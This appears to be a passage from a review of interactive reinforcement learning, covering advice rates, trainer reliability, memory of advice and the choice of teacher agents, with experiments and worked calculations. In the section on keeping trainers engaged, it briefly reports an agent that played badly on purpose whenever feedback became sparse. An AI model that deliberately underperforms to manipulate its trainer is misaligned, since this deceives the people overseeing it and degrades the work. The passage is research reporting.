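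S × K / [ (1 − γ)⁵ × d² ]

where S is the number of states. K is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain it. K is close to 1 when the data come from a near-perfect expert, and the number of actions no longer appears in the formula. A pessimistic agent can therefore learn from very good advice without trying all the alternatives, which is a real exception to the case for sparse advice.

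The exception fails when the best route includes a step the trainer never takes. If advice at every step comes from the trainer that always moves the cup first, the data contain no examples of the robot cleaning the free side first, so K is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Pessimism would also discourage the robot from trying that order.

### How a student can surpass its trainer

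Since finite advice doesn't determine the final policy, a student can end up better than an imperfect trainer. In *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016) tried to calculate how much such a trainer helps or hinders learning along the way. Their student combines the advice of several teachers by majority vote. In each round, it follows this combined teacher with a probability that shrinks from round to round, and its own policy otherwise. It then uses all the data to estimate how the task works and plans a new policy from the estimates.

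They measure performance by regret, the reward the student misses compared with the best policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most of the order

(1 − β + ρβ) × H × S × √( A × T × log(AT/δ) )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the upper limit on how much the long-run prospects of different states can differ. β is the teacher's smallest share in any round, and ρ is the teacher's regret divided by the learner's regret when it learns alone. Without the first factor, this is the bound for the same learner without a teacher. A perfect teacher has ρ = 0, which reduces the first factor to 1 − β. A teacher with more regret than the lone learner has ρ above 1, which raises the factor above 1.

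The proof assumes a finite task in which the student can always return to any state that matters in the long run, so no mistake is permanent. It also assumes advice for every state and a large enough H.

The teacher's guaranteed benefit is small when the teacher withdraws. In the experiments, the teacher's share halved each round for ten rounds, so β was 1/1,024 and even a perfect teacher would lower the regret bound by only 0.1 per cent. A larger bound for bad teachers doesn't prove that they do harm, because the actual regret could be far below the bound.

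The ratio ρ is more informative, because it changes over time. A fixed, imperfect teacher loses a steady amount per step, while the learner loses less per step as it improves. Suppose the teacher loses 0.05 per step and the learner alone loses 10√T in total. After 10,000 steps, the teacher has lost 500 and the learner 1,000, so ρ is 0.5. They are level after 40,000 steps, and after 160,000 the teacher has lost twice as much, so advice that used to help the learner now hinders it. Zhan and colleagues warn that even high-quality knowledge can do harm once the learner can outperform the teacher it came from.

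In a combination lock, a grid of rooms and a block-moving puzzle, students with perfect teachers matched the best policy from the start. Students whose teachers gave random or deliberately bad advice also learned the best policy, but more slowly than students without teachers. The experiments didn't test the more common case of a competent teacher with a few bad habits. The Atari students in İlhan and colleagues' work that outscored their teachers are better evidence for that case.

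Imitation can also take a student past its teacher, but the lead may not last. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) describes a simple model with two decisions, in which the student learns only to match its teacher. The student's success rate rises from 9.9 to 82.0 per cent, above the teacher's 68.9, then falls back to the teacher's level as it matches the teacher more closely. This happens because the training penalizes differences from the teacher, even when they are improvements. Learning from reward as well would give the student an incentive to keep its improvement.

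The agent can improve in this way only if it can try the better action. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent may miss the best policy if imperfect advice discourages certain actions in advance and the agent never performs them. A ban can have this effect even when the trainer rarely gives advice. The cleaning robot's filter against failed states is safe because it removes only actions that lead to those states and leaves the shortest solution available. But if the trainer gave one rule before training, "never clean before moving the cup", and the robot always obeyed, it would never find the shorter route however long it practised.

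## How much advice to give, when, and how reliable it must be

The cleaning robot gives a first idea of how much worse an agent does when it makes more of the choices itself. In 2016, Cruz and colleagues trained robots at advice rates from L = 0.1 to L = 0.9, with 100 runs per setting and a trainer that was always right (C = 1). All the robots had the filter against failed states, so even those without a trainer finished every episode. Without a trainer, the robots took about 100 actions per episode at the start and fewer than 20 within 100 episodes.

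At L = 0.3, the robots already took fewer actions in the early episodes. After 50 episodes, the average reward was above 0.8 at every advice rate, and also without a trainer. Advice helped the robots learn faster but hardly improved their final reward, since the task yields at most 0.86.

Some of that early speed also belongs to the trainer, because Cruz and colleagues counted actions while it was still advising.

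### A trainer who fades out

The tiring trainer, whose advice rate shrinks by 5 per cent after every episode, gives most of its help at the start. If the first rate is L₀, the rates over all episodes add up to

L₀ (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = L₀ / (1 − 0.95) = 20 L₀

For L₀ = 0.9 the sum is 18. If all episodes were equally long, this trainer would give as much advice in total as one that picked every action for 18 episodes and then left. A steady trainer at L = 0.2 would overtake it within 90 episodes. (Early episodes are longer, so the true total is somewhat higher.)

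By episode 50 the advice rate has fallen to 0.07, so the robots make nearly all their later choices themselves. That seems worth the temporary dip in performance as advice becomes less frequent, but Cruz and colleagues did not test which moments are best for giving it.

### How often the trainer can be wrong

Cruz and colleagues also fixed L at 0.5 and varied consistency from 0.1 to 0.9. Below 0.5, where the trainer's bad suggestions outnumber its good ones, advice slowed the robots down. From 0.5 upward, advice helped in the early episodes, but at every consistency tested, the robots ended up with less reward than robots without a trainer.

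A rough calculation shows why advice helps early and hurts later. The filter leaves a robot four or five actions in each state on the shortest path. A beginner that picks one at random finds the best action 20 to 25 per cent of the time, so a trainer who is right half the time does better. A robot that has learned the task chooses wrongly only when it explores, and with ε = 0.1 this makes about 8 per cent of its own choices wrong. A trainer with C = 0.9 is wrong in 10 per cent of the choices it takes over. The same trainer therefore helps a beginner but slightly hinders a robot that has finished learning, which is a better reason for the trainer to withdraw than any worry about supervised learning.

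In the 2019 study, Cruz and colleagues removed the filter and trained 100 robots per setting. They combined advice rates of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with four levels of consistency and five of obedience. Raising the rate added little. With perfect advice, the reward passed 0.5 at every rate, and at C = 0.75 it fell slightly as the trainer spoke more often. Consistency mattered much more, as the results at L = 0.25 show:

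| Consistency C | Reward compared with learning alone |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | Hardly better |
| 0.80 | About the same |
| 0.95 | Close to the result with perfect advice |
| 1.00 | Much higher, even when the robot follows only a quarter of the advice |

Going from 0.8 to 0.95 sounds like a small improvement, but it cuts the share of wrong advice from one piece in five to one in twenty. Over a 15-step episode, the probability that the trainer gives no wrong advice at all is

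(1 − L(1 − C))¹⁵

This treats every step as open to advice and the trainer's errors as independent. The figures are this reference's own:

| Advice rate L | C = 0.75 | C = 0.8 | C = 0.9 | C = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38% | 46% | 68% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 21% | 46% | 68% |
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 21% | 46% |

When a trainer with C = 0.8 gives advice at only a quarter of the steps, more than half of all episodes still contain at least one wrong suggestion. Advising more often makes errors more likely, so a trainer with C = 0.95 who advises at every step is as likely to give at least one wrong suggestion in an episode as the trainer with C = 0.8.

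### What one mistake costs

The harm from a wrong suggestion depends on what the robot can still do afterwards. With the 2016 filter, bad advice usually adds one or two steps, which lowers the reward by 0.01 to 0.02. Without the filter, bad advice often turns a reward of up to 0.86 into −1. That is a loss of up to 1.86, about the same as 90 two-step detours.

The robot also loses the rest of the episode, and so the chance to learn about the later steps. This is why C = 0.5 could still speed up learning in 2016, while C = 0.75 helped little in 2019. Advice therefore has to be much more reliable in tasks where one mistake ends the episode than in tasks where the learner can recover.

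### Ignoring some of the advice

Low obedience helped the robots when their trainer was inconsistent. Robots that followed a quarter of the advice then did much better than robots that followed all of it, but with a good trainer, the robots that followed all of it did better.

This result is less informative than it seems, because if the robot decides afresh each time whether to obey, its behaviour depends only on the product L × O. A robot at L = 1 and O = 0.25 follows advice as often as one at L = 0.25 and O = 1. Lowering obedience therefore has the same effect as giving advice less often, and the robot is as likely to ignore a good suggestion as a bad one.

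With L and O both at 0.25, their product is one in 16, so the robot follows advice less than once in a 15-action episode on average. When that advice was always right, the robots still collected much more reward than robots that learned alone. This result is the best evidence from this task that a trainer can say very little and still be useful.

Cruz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, varying the robot's obedience over time. The robot would obey often at first, rely more on itself as it gains experience, and rely on the trainer again if it enters unfamiliar territory and its reward drops.

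### Spending a fixed budget

The cleaning robot's trainer speaks at random moments. A teacher with a limited number of suggestions can choose its moments instead, and Torrey and Taylor compared several ways of choosing. Their most demanding rule, mistake correcting, works like this:

1. The student reaches a state and announces the action it intends to take.
2. The teacher checks that it has advice left to give.
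3. It checks that the state is important enough.
4. It compares the announced action with its own choice, and stays silent if they match.
5. If they differ, it names its own action and deducts one from the budget.

Early advising checks only whether any of the advice budget remains, so the teacher spends it all on the first states the student meets. Importance advising also checks whether the state is important enough to advise on. Predictive advising is for students who don't announce their intended actions, so the teacher trains a classifier on the student's previous episode to guess the student's next action.

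The importance of a state is the gap between the best and worst action in the teacher's own table:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

If every action leads to much the same result, the gap is small and advice would be wasted. But the formula can also miss steps where a beginner might need advice, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose the teacher knows the correct values and the filter is on. At the second step of the shortest solution, going right is worth 0.18 and putting the sponge back is worth 0.13, so the importance is 0.05. At the last step, dropping the sponge is worth 1 and wandering off is worth 0.79, so the importance is 0.21. With a threshold of 0.1, the teacher would advise a beginner at the last step but not at the second.

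Much of this difference comes from discounting, which shrinks all values far from the goal. Without the filter, the measure fails in another way, because every state on the path then has some action that ruins the attempt. Every state therefore has an importance above 1, even if the student already knows to avoid that action.

Torrey and Taylor tested the rules mainly in Pac-Man, with a budget of 1,000 suggestions for 1,000 training episodes. A single well-played game has about twice as many steps as there were suggestions. They regularly paused training to test the students without advice or exploration, so the scores reflect what the students had learned.

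Students with the 16 simple features, who eventually score about 2,600 points, learned faster under every advising rule. Mistake correcting and predictive advising worked best, with no significant difference between them. For students with the 7 engineered features, who reach about 3,800, early advice made no significant difference. Importance advising helped, predictive advising helped more, and mistake correcting helped most. The same 1,000 suggestions could therefore make no significant difference or help a good deal, depending on when the teacher gave them.

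The best timing also varied. Teachers of the simpler students did best when they used most of the advice budget in the first 10 episodes. With the more capable students, the best importance advisers spread it over 20 episodes, the best predictive advisers over 60, and the best mistake correctors over 100. A teacher had to give its advice sooner if the student was going to overtake it. Giving advice early is therefore a decent rule for a student with a simple policy to learn, but a poor one for a student with more to discover.

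These comparisons somewhat favour the selective rules, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair and reported the best. The advantages were also smaller in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The teacher could give only 100 suggestions in this task, fewer than the steps in one good attempt. It could predict the student's action only about half the time, and predictive advising was often no better than early advising. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) replaced the fixed rule with a teacher that learned when to use its limited advice.

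### Letting the student ask

A teacher who corrects only mistakes gives little advice but still has to watch all the time. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues measured this effort by the number of states the teacher has to assess and by the time until the teacher can leave. Which measure matters depends on the setting. Someone in a self-driving car is there for the whole journey anyway but doesn't want to watch every turn, while an expert who visits a laboratory would like to finish early.

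The experiment used the same Pac-Man game with the 7 features. After 200 training episodes, students whose teacher corrected important mistakes scored 3,056 points on average, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. But that teacher had to keep watching for about 90 episodes before its advice budget ran out, while a teacher that corrected every mistake from the start could stop watching after about 10.

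Alternatively, the student can decide when to ask for advice. Amir and colleagues tried three rules for this. Under the first, the student asked when the gap between its highest and lowest action values was above 50, a sign that the state was important. Under the second, it asked when the gap was below 30, a sign that it couldn't tell the actions apart. Under the third, it asked when the state was unlike any it had visited.

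All three learned faster than students without advice, with no significant difference between them. Students following the first two rules ask for advice in opposite situations, so the similar results suggest that a beginner's values, which it is still learning, are a poor guide to where it needs help.

Amir and colleagues therefore split the decision between student and teacher. The student asks for attention, and the teacher looks at the state and decides whether to give advice. Once the teacher has stepped in, it keeps watching until the student no longer needs help, then stops until the next request. This joint method required less of the teacher's attention than constant watching, and Amir and colleagues report similar gains in learning.

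Students that use neural networks need another way to recognise unfamiliar states. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2019) uses two extra networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent trains on. A large error means the state is new to the agent. In the experiment, three agents, none of them an expert, learned together to cover three landmarks on a grid. An agent asked for advice when its error was high, and the others answered if they judged themselves experienced enough. Each agent had one budget for asking and another for answering.

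A student that asks for advice only in unfamiliar states may miss what a late-arriving teacher could offer. Suppose the cleaning robot has practised alone and settled on the longer route before an expert arrives. The robot has seen these states hundreds of times, so it doesn't ask, and the expert can't tell it about the shorter route. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) addressed this by training the second network only on states where the student had received advice. A state then counts as new until the student has received advice there, however often it has visited. The method matched existing ones in ordinary conditions and did significantly better where those tend to fail.

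### Advice the agent remembers

In the methods described so far, each suggestion affects one choice, so the trainer has to repeat it when the agent returns to the same state, which is tedious for a person. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that always follows a new suggestion and stores it with the state. When the agent returns to that state and the trainer gives no new advice, it repeats the stored action with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and falls by 5 per cent each episode. Otherwise it chooses an action by the epsilon-greedy rule.

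They tested this in Mountain Car, divided into 400 states, with simulated trainers of three kinds. The "realistic" one copies the accuracy and availability that an earlier trial found in people. Each trainer stayed silent about states on which the agent already had stored advice, which gives these average numbers of suggestions per experiment:

| Trainer | Advice is right | Trainer is available | Suggestions without memory | Suggestions with memory |
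|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 54,083 | 253 |
| Realistic | 95% | 47% | 134,590 | 255 |
| Pessimistic | 47% | 24% | 193,170 | 63 |

With the realistic trainer, memory reduced the number of suggestions by a factor of more than 500. The agent also learned faster, almost as fast as with the optimistic trainer. Without memory, worse trainers made more suggestions because their agents needed more steps.

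Bignold and colleagues describe perfect advice at every step as "essentially a supervised learning task". Like Cruz's version of the claim, this is accurate only about who picks the actions.

Mistakes are more serious when the agent remembers advice, because it meets the same error on every visit instead of probably getting a right suggestion the next time. At 95 per cent accuracy, about 13 of the 255 stored suggestions are wrong. An agent that always obeyed its stored advice did very well for a few episodes, then got stuck as the wrong entries accumulated. The other agent became less likely to follow stored advice over time, which let it overcome the wrong entries. This was not enough with the pessimistic trainer, whose student did better without a memory.

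Storing advice can also help because it lets a student try the same advice again. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, point out that in a noisy environment, trying an advised action once may not be enough to learn its value. Their students chose between exploring, asking for advice and reusing old advice, and significantly outperformed students that couldn't reuse it.

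A rule can cover many states at once. In Mountain Car, two rules are enough: accelerate right if the car is moving right, and accelerate left otherwise. Bignold and colleagues found that two rules worked about as well as 254 separate suggestions. In a driving simulation, two rules about turning away from obstacles did as well as 232 suggestions. A rule probably takes more thought than a single suggestion, though, and they didn't measure how long people would need to write one.

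In the same study, even a small amount of correct advice left some agents worse off than agents without a trainer. Their trainers knew only what to do at the bottom of the valley and gave just 45 suggestions or 3 rules. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the stored advice faded too slowly, so the agents kept following it when they should have relied on their own learning.

### Little work or few decisions

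"As little advice as possible" can mean little work for the trainer or few of the agent's decisions settled by advice. While each suggestion affects one choice, the two go together. Once the agent stores advice, they come apart:

| Arrangement | Work for the trainer | Choices that advice settles |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic trainer, no memory | 134,590 suggestions | 47% throughout |
| Realistic trainer, with memory | 255 suggestions | Up to 80% at first where the agent has stored advice |
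| Two rules, with memory | 2 rules | Up to 80% at first in nearly every state |
| Correcting important mistakes in Pac-Man | 1,000 suggestions, plus constant watching | A small fraction |

If each episode multiplies the probability of reusing advice by 0.95, it stays above 47 per cent for the first 10 episodes after the start. During that time, an agent that remembers advice chooses its own actions less often in states it has advice for than an agent whose trainer keeps giving advice, and its trainer has almost no work left to do.

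The reasons for limiting advice divide in the same way. Torrey and Taylor want to spare people's patience, which depends on the number of messages and the time spent watching. The worry that the agent never gets to know the alternatives concerns all its decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, so an advice rate that counts only live suggestions can't show whether that worry applies. For stored advice, the speed at which it fades is a more useful measure.

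### Reusing advice in similar states

A memory of exact states is almost useless to a robot with a camera, because no two images are quite the same. Broad-persistent advising, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, sorts states into groups and stores one piece of advice for each. In *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Bignold and colleagues (2022) report that a simulated robot crossing a room using images from above settled on a good policy slightly earlier with such a memory than without one.

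The grouping can be very coarse. In that kind of robot task, the usual method for choosing the number of groups gave just four. An agent may then carry out advice meant for one corner of the room in another. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replaced the groups with a learned measure of similarity:

1. A teacher plays the task, and a network learns to predict its action from the last 16 states.
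2. The network's internal summary of those 16 states becomes the key under which the student stores advice.
3. When the trainer is silent, the student looks for stored keys that closely resemble the current one and takes the five best matches.
4. If the five suggest sufficiently similar actions, the student may use the majority choice, or the average if actions are continuous. The probability again starts at 80 per cent, but it fades more slowly.

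They tested this on balancing a pole, with separate versions for discrete and continuous forces, and on a simulated four-legged walker called Ant. In a harder version, the walker couldn't sense its own forward or sideways speed. The trainer was available at half the steps and always right. The students reused stored advice this many times on average:

| Memory | Pole, discrete | Pole, continuous | Ant | Ant, speed hidden |
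|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact states | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of states | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| Learned similarity, first type of network | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Learned similarity, second type of network | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Learned similarity gave the fastest early progress, most clearly when the walker's speed was hidden. In the ordinary Ant task it did so with fewer reuses than the groups, so the quality of the match mattered more than the number of reuses. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from the first step, supervised learning on the teacher's actions. The teacher has to perform the task for this step before any advising starts, so counting only the suggestions understates the trainer's work.

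Reusing advice could hurt performance later in training. On the continuous pole task, reward fell in later episodes, probably because the students were still averaging in advice that no longer fitted. When Liang and Cruz loosened the similarity requirement in Ant, students reused more advice and learned faster at first, but then failed to settle on a good policy. A trainer that was right 90 per cent of the time also hurt performance, because the memory retrieves advice from similar situations without checking whether it was good. Liang and Cruz suggest making stored advice fade faster or drawing on fewer memories as training goes on.

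## Expert, non-expert and artificial trainers

The "realistic" trainer in the Mountain Car experiments with memory is modelled on ten university students. They had no experience with machine learning, but the experimenters had told them how to get the car out of the valley.

Whether a trainer counts as an expert depends on what a trainer has to be good at. One person may know the task, another may know how the learner uses advice, and a third may be good at seeing what advice a particular learner needs. A person who has wiped tables for forty years knows where the cup should go, but probably wouldn't guess that the cleaning robot keeps no record of the advice it gets. A trained agent may know one way of cleaning the table perfectly but not know what to do in the situations that beginners get into.

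### Ten people who judged and ten who suggested

Bignold and colleagues ran the trial to compare two ways of giving advice. After a five-minute introduction, twenty students each trained a Q-learning agent that drove the car. Ten of them judged the car's last action, pressing one key to approve, which added 1 to its reward, or another to disapprove, which subtracted 1. The other ten suggested actions, pressing one key for left or another for right, and the car always followed the suggestion. Everyone could also do nothing. They had half a second per step to respond, and could make this a quarter longer or shorter. Training ended when the person thought the car had learned, or got tired of helping.

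For their simulated trainers, Bignold and colleagues later took these figures from the trial:

| | Judging | Suggesting |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps with advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |

The people who suggested also gave advice on more than twice as many steps in total. They were more confident in their advice and thought the car followed it better. Most people in both groups were content with the time they spent.

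With ten people per group, some of these differences could be due to chance. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike, is below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues set their limit at 0.1146 because the groups were small. That is also the exact p-value of the weakest result they call significant, so they probably chose the limit after seeing the results. Under the usual limit, the differences in accuracy and number of steps are significant, but the difference in how often people gave advice, with a p-value of 0.11, is not.

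### Half a second to decide

Pressing the two keys at random would be right about half the time if half the car's actions were good, so the judges seem to have done no better than chance. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, because they knew the solution as well as the other group did. Bignold and colleagues suspect that many judgements arrived one step late.

A late suggestion does little harm in this task, because the best direction stays the same until the car turns round. If it changes once every 20 steps, a trainer who is always one step late is still right 95 per cent of the time. A late judgement lands on a different action from the one the person was looking at, and an untrained car rarely picks the same action twice in a row. Let q be the probability that the car's action is good. If its actions are independent of each other, a perfect judge who is always one step late is right with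 probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This is 56 per cent if a third of the car's actions are good and 50 per cent if half are, so even a perfect judge would look almost useless with this delay. The formula and figures are this reference's own.

The location of the errors fits this explanation. Wrong suggestions were most common in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes. Wrong judgements had no obvious pattern.

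The judges were also generous, with 66 per cent of their judgements positive on average and nobody's share below 57 per cent. If a third of the actions were good, someone who approved of two thirds of them without looking would be right 44 per cent of the time. The observed 48 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well people can judge driving. It may mostly reflect the half-second steps and a habit of praising, which trainers in Sophie's kitchen used partly to give hints.

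### Keeping the trainer interested

People also get bored. Bignold and colleagues describe an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a learner kept asking its teachers questions. Some teachers said the questions made them "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. Interactive reinforcement learning usually lets trainers decide when to give advice, which may be less annoying, but they still have to advise one state at a time.

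One remedy is to show trainers information about the agent that keeps them involved. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tried this with 51 people who used only praise and criticism to teach agents to play Tetris. Some trainers saw a bar chart of the agent's performance in the current and past games. Others saw a chart of its uncertainty about each move, and a control group saw neither.

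Both charts made people train longer and give more feedback. The uncertainty chart produced the most feedback, but agents trained by people who saw it played worse than the control group's agents. Only the performance chart improved the agents' play.

The way the program calculated uncertainty suggests what went wrong. It took the three most similar states in which the trainer had already given feedback, measured how different each was from the current state, and combined these distances, nearest first:

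U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Suppose the distances are 2, 4 and 6, so that U is 3.2. If the trainer presses either key, the current state joins the list at distance zero, the distances become 0, 2 and 4, and U falls to 1.2. The bar drops by the same amount whether the trainer praised a good move or a bad one, so a trainer who wants to shrink it only has to press keys. Li and colleagues quote "you get what you measure", a maxim from management research.

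They also describe an agent from earlier work that played badly on purpose whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. Its trainers gave feedback more often, but it performed worse than agents that played as well as they could. Raising the availability of feedback is easy, but it does little on its own to improve performance.

### Knowing the task and knowing the robot

Few studies compare experts and non-experts directly, though Suay's (2016) dissertation on teaching robots comes close. Small battery-powered toy bugs wandered around a table, and a humanoid robot had to sweep them towards a marked spot, pick them up there with a magnet, and wait the rest of the time. Thirty-one people had ten minutes to teach the robot with each of three methods. Six called themselves expert roboticists, and the rest were novices or had no background in robotics.

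With interactive reinforcement learning, the participants rewarded or punished the robot's actions and could narrow its choice of next action. In ten minutes, even the most successful participant got the robot to prefer the right action in only about 22 per cent of states. The researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked, could teach the task in that time.

Anyone can see when a toy is within reach, so knowledge of the task can't explain the gap. Ten minutes is very little time for this kind of learner. The robot's table had 100 states and three actions, or 300 values. Sweeping took about 5 seconds and picking up about 9, so if an action took 5 seconds on average, ten minutes allowed 120 actions. A teacher who doesn't know that the robot learns each state separately has no reason to use those actions sparingly. Many participants saw no improvement until the end, and some stopped giving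 rewards or changed their approach to see whether the robot would respond better. They were also poor at judging how much it had learned, since their satisfaction with the robot had almost no correlation (0.16) with how many actions it got right.

In another method, people moved the robot's arms through the task. One expert taught both sweeping and picking up with a single demonstration of each, by first putting the toys in the right places by hand. None of the 31 participants taught sweeping successfully this way, because they let the toys move out of place and the robot learned the wrong rules about which steps had to come first.

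The participants did best with a supervised method, in which the robot asked for the right action when it was unsure and people could correct it when it was wrong. This matches the live study by Judah and colleagues, where people with limited time also achieved more with a purely supervised learner. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the supervised learner also applied each label to nearby positions, while the table of values did not. Several people corrected the robot too late and attached the right action to the wrong situation, much as the judges in Mountain Car probably did.

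An expert's rewards can also differ from a novice's. Suay trained the same kind of robot to sort objects, giving rewards on a fixed schedule. In the larger version of the task, the rewards totaled 58 on average when Suay could also guide the robot's next action, and −75 without guidance, when the robot made more mistakes. An expert who follows a protocol lets the total go negative when the robot performs badly, whereas most novices in the other studies kept praising.

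Guidance also shortened Suay's training time from 55 minutes to 31. Non-experts may gain even more from it. In Thomaz and Breazeal's follow-up study of Sophie's kitchen, adding a guidance channel cut the number of attempts by 49 per cent for non-experts and, according to Suay, by 30 per cent for experts. Experts plausibly gained less because they already knew what the algorithm does with a reward, and so had less need for a second way to communicate with it.

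### When the teacher is only moderately good

A teacher's skill matters less if the learner can correct what it was taught. Suay tested this in a simulated football exercise in which three players try to keep the ball away from two opponents. Three people with different levels of skill each played 20 episodes, and a program condensed each person's choices into a few rules. One person finished in less than three minutes, and four rules reproduced more than 87 per cent of that person's choices.

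The players then learned by SARSA. At each decision, they followed the rules with a probability that shrank as training went on, and otherwise used their own values. Players that only followed the rules performed poorly, since four rules don't cover every situation on the pitch. As starting points, however, demonstrations from all three teachers improved the players' final performance, and the best results came from combining the best demonstrations of two teachers. The agents could surpass a mediocre teacher once the advice had faded, but these results don't show that a teacher's skill is irrelevant.

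### Advice the robot mishears

A trainer can also be right and still end up giving wrong advice, because the robot misunderstands it. In *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) let people advise the cleaning robot by voice and hand gestures, both of which a computer can get wrong. Their system works like this:

1. One program recognises the spoken command and another the gesture. Each also gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
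2. If the two commands differ, the system takes the one with the higher confidence.
3. If they agree, the system adds the confidences. If they differ, it subtracts the smaller from the larger.
4. It takes the natural logarithm of 1 plus the result and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.
5. The filter against failed states can still block the advice, however confident the system is.

Suppose the speech program recognizes "go left" with confidence 0.8 and the gesture program recognizes the same command with confidence 0.6. The sum is 1.4, and adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.88. If the gesture program recognizes "go right" instead, the difference is 0.2, and the same calculation gives only 0.18. If the two programs contradict each other with equal confidence, the result is zero, which is sensible because the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

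The robots did best with both channels of advice and the check against failed states. For a robot at home, consistency C therefore measures every step from the person's intention to the robot's interpretation, so a better microphone might raise it more than a better trainer would.

### The best performer is not always the best teacher

Trained agents don't speak unclearly or get bored as human trainers can, but they may still differ in how well they teach. Cruz and colleagues used the unfiltered version of the cleaning task to test whether the agent that performs best is the best choice of trainer. They trained 100 agents without help for 3,000 episodes each and selected three. Two were specialists, one that nearly always took the shorter route and one that nearly always took the longer route. The third, which they call the polymath, used both about equally.

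| Agent | Average visits per state | Standard deviation of visits | Total reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the shorter route | 1,121 | 1,571 | 333 |
| Specialist in the longer route | 1,561 | 1,629 | −535 |
| Polymath | 1,308 | 948 | −13 |

The specialist in the shorter route and the polymath then each trained 100 new agents, with an advice rate of 0.25. Agents trained by the specialist learned faster than agents without a trainer, but collected only slightly more reward, and after 400 episodes the two groups were at a similar level. Agents trained by the polymath learned faster still and ended up with more reward. They also resembled each other more in which states they visited.

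The specialist had never been in some of the states that its students reached. Its action values there were still the random numbers it started with, so its "best" action was a guess. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a student spends three quarters of its time in states the specialist knows perfectly. In the remaining quarter, the specialist picks one of seven actions at random, and only one of them is right. Its average consistency is then

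0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/7 ≈ 0.79

In the same version of the task, advice with a consistency of 0.8 was about as good as no advice. An agent that never puts a foot wrong on its own route could therefore be nearly worthless as a trainer. (The shares are invented for the example.)

Cruz and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing a trainer from a set A of trained agents:

T\* = the agent i in A with the smallest σᵢ

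Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the number of times agent i visited each state. A small value means the agent visited the states about equally often.

The rule can favour an agent simply because it has trained less. If an agent trains for half as long with the same habits, its visit counts and σ are halved, which makes it look like a better trainer. An agent that has never trained has a σ of zero and ranks first. The rule therefore makes sense only for agents with the same amount of training. Dividing σ by the average number of visits would remove the effect of training time. The polymath still ranks first with 0.73, but the specialists swap places, with 1.04 for the longer route and 1.40 for the shorter one. Even this version would favour an agent that spread its visits evenly but learned little.

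The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one trainer of each kind in one task with 53 states and two routes. The gap in reward is only about 0.12 per episode, and it includes mistakes the agents made while still learning, so the polymath may have been competent by the end.

### Steady players in Pac-Man

Pac-Man has far too many states for anyone to count visits to each of them. Fachantidis and colleagues looked for other signs of a good teacher there. They trained six teachers for 1,000 episodes. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors γ. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor. It values an action by how much more than the agent's average reward it brings:

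Q(s, a) = the expected sum of (rₜ₊ₖ − ρ), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

where ρ is the agent's average reward per step. An action gets a high value if it is followed by a stretch of better-than-average rewards.

The teachers then played 500 games alone. The last column gives the coefficient of variation of their scores, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. A low value means the teacher played consistently.

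| Teacher | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.05 | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.2 | 2,668 | 0.47 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.999 | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.6 | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 0.28 |

Each teacher advised five kinds of student, which also differed in discount factor, at every fourth step until it had given 1,000 suggestions. The R-learning teacher had the lowest score, yet it improved the score of every kind of student and taught almost as well as the teacher with γ = 0.999. These two were the steadiest players and the most helpful teachers. Matching the discount factors of teacher and student had no clear advantage, and the teacher with γ = 0.2 significantly harmed students with the same γ.

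Fachantidis and colleagues point out that a teacher's action values estimate how well an action will turn out if the student then plays like the teacher, which a student that gets only occasional advice will not do. For instance, a teacher might steer Pac-Man down a corridor with a ghost close behind because the teacher knows where to turn off. A student that misses the turning would have been better off with a less ambitious suggestion. Perhaps a steady player makes a good teacher because its moves still work out reasonably well when the next few go wrong. This is a different reason from the polymath's, though both concern what happens when the student departs from the teacher's preferred moves.

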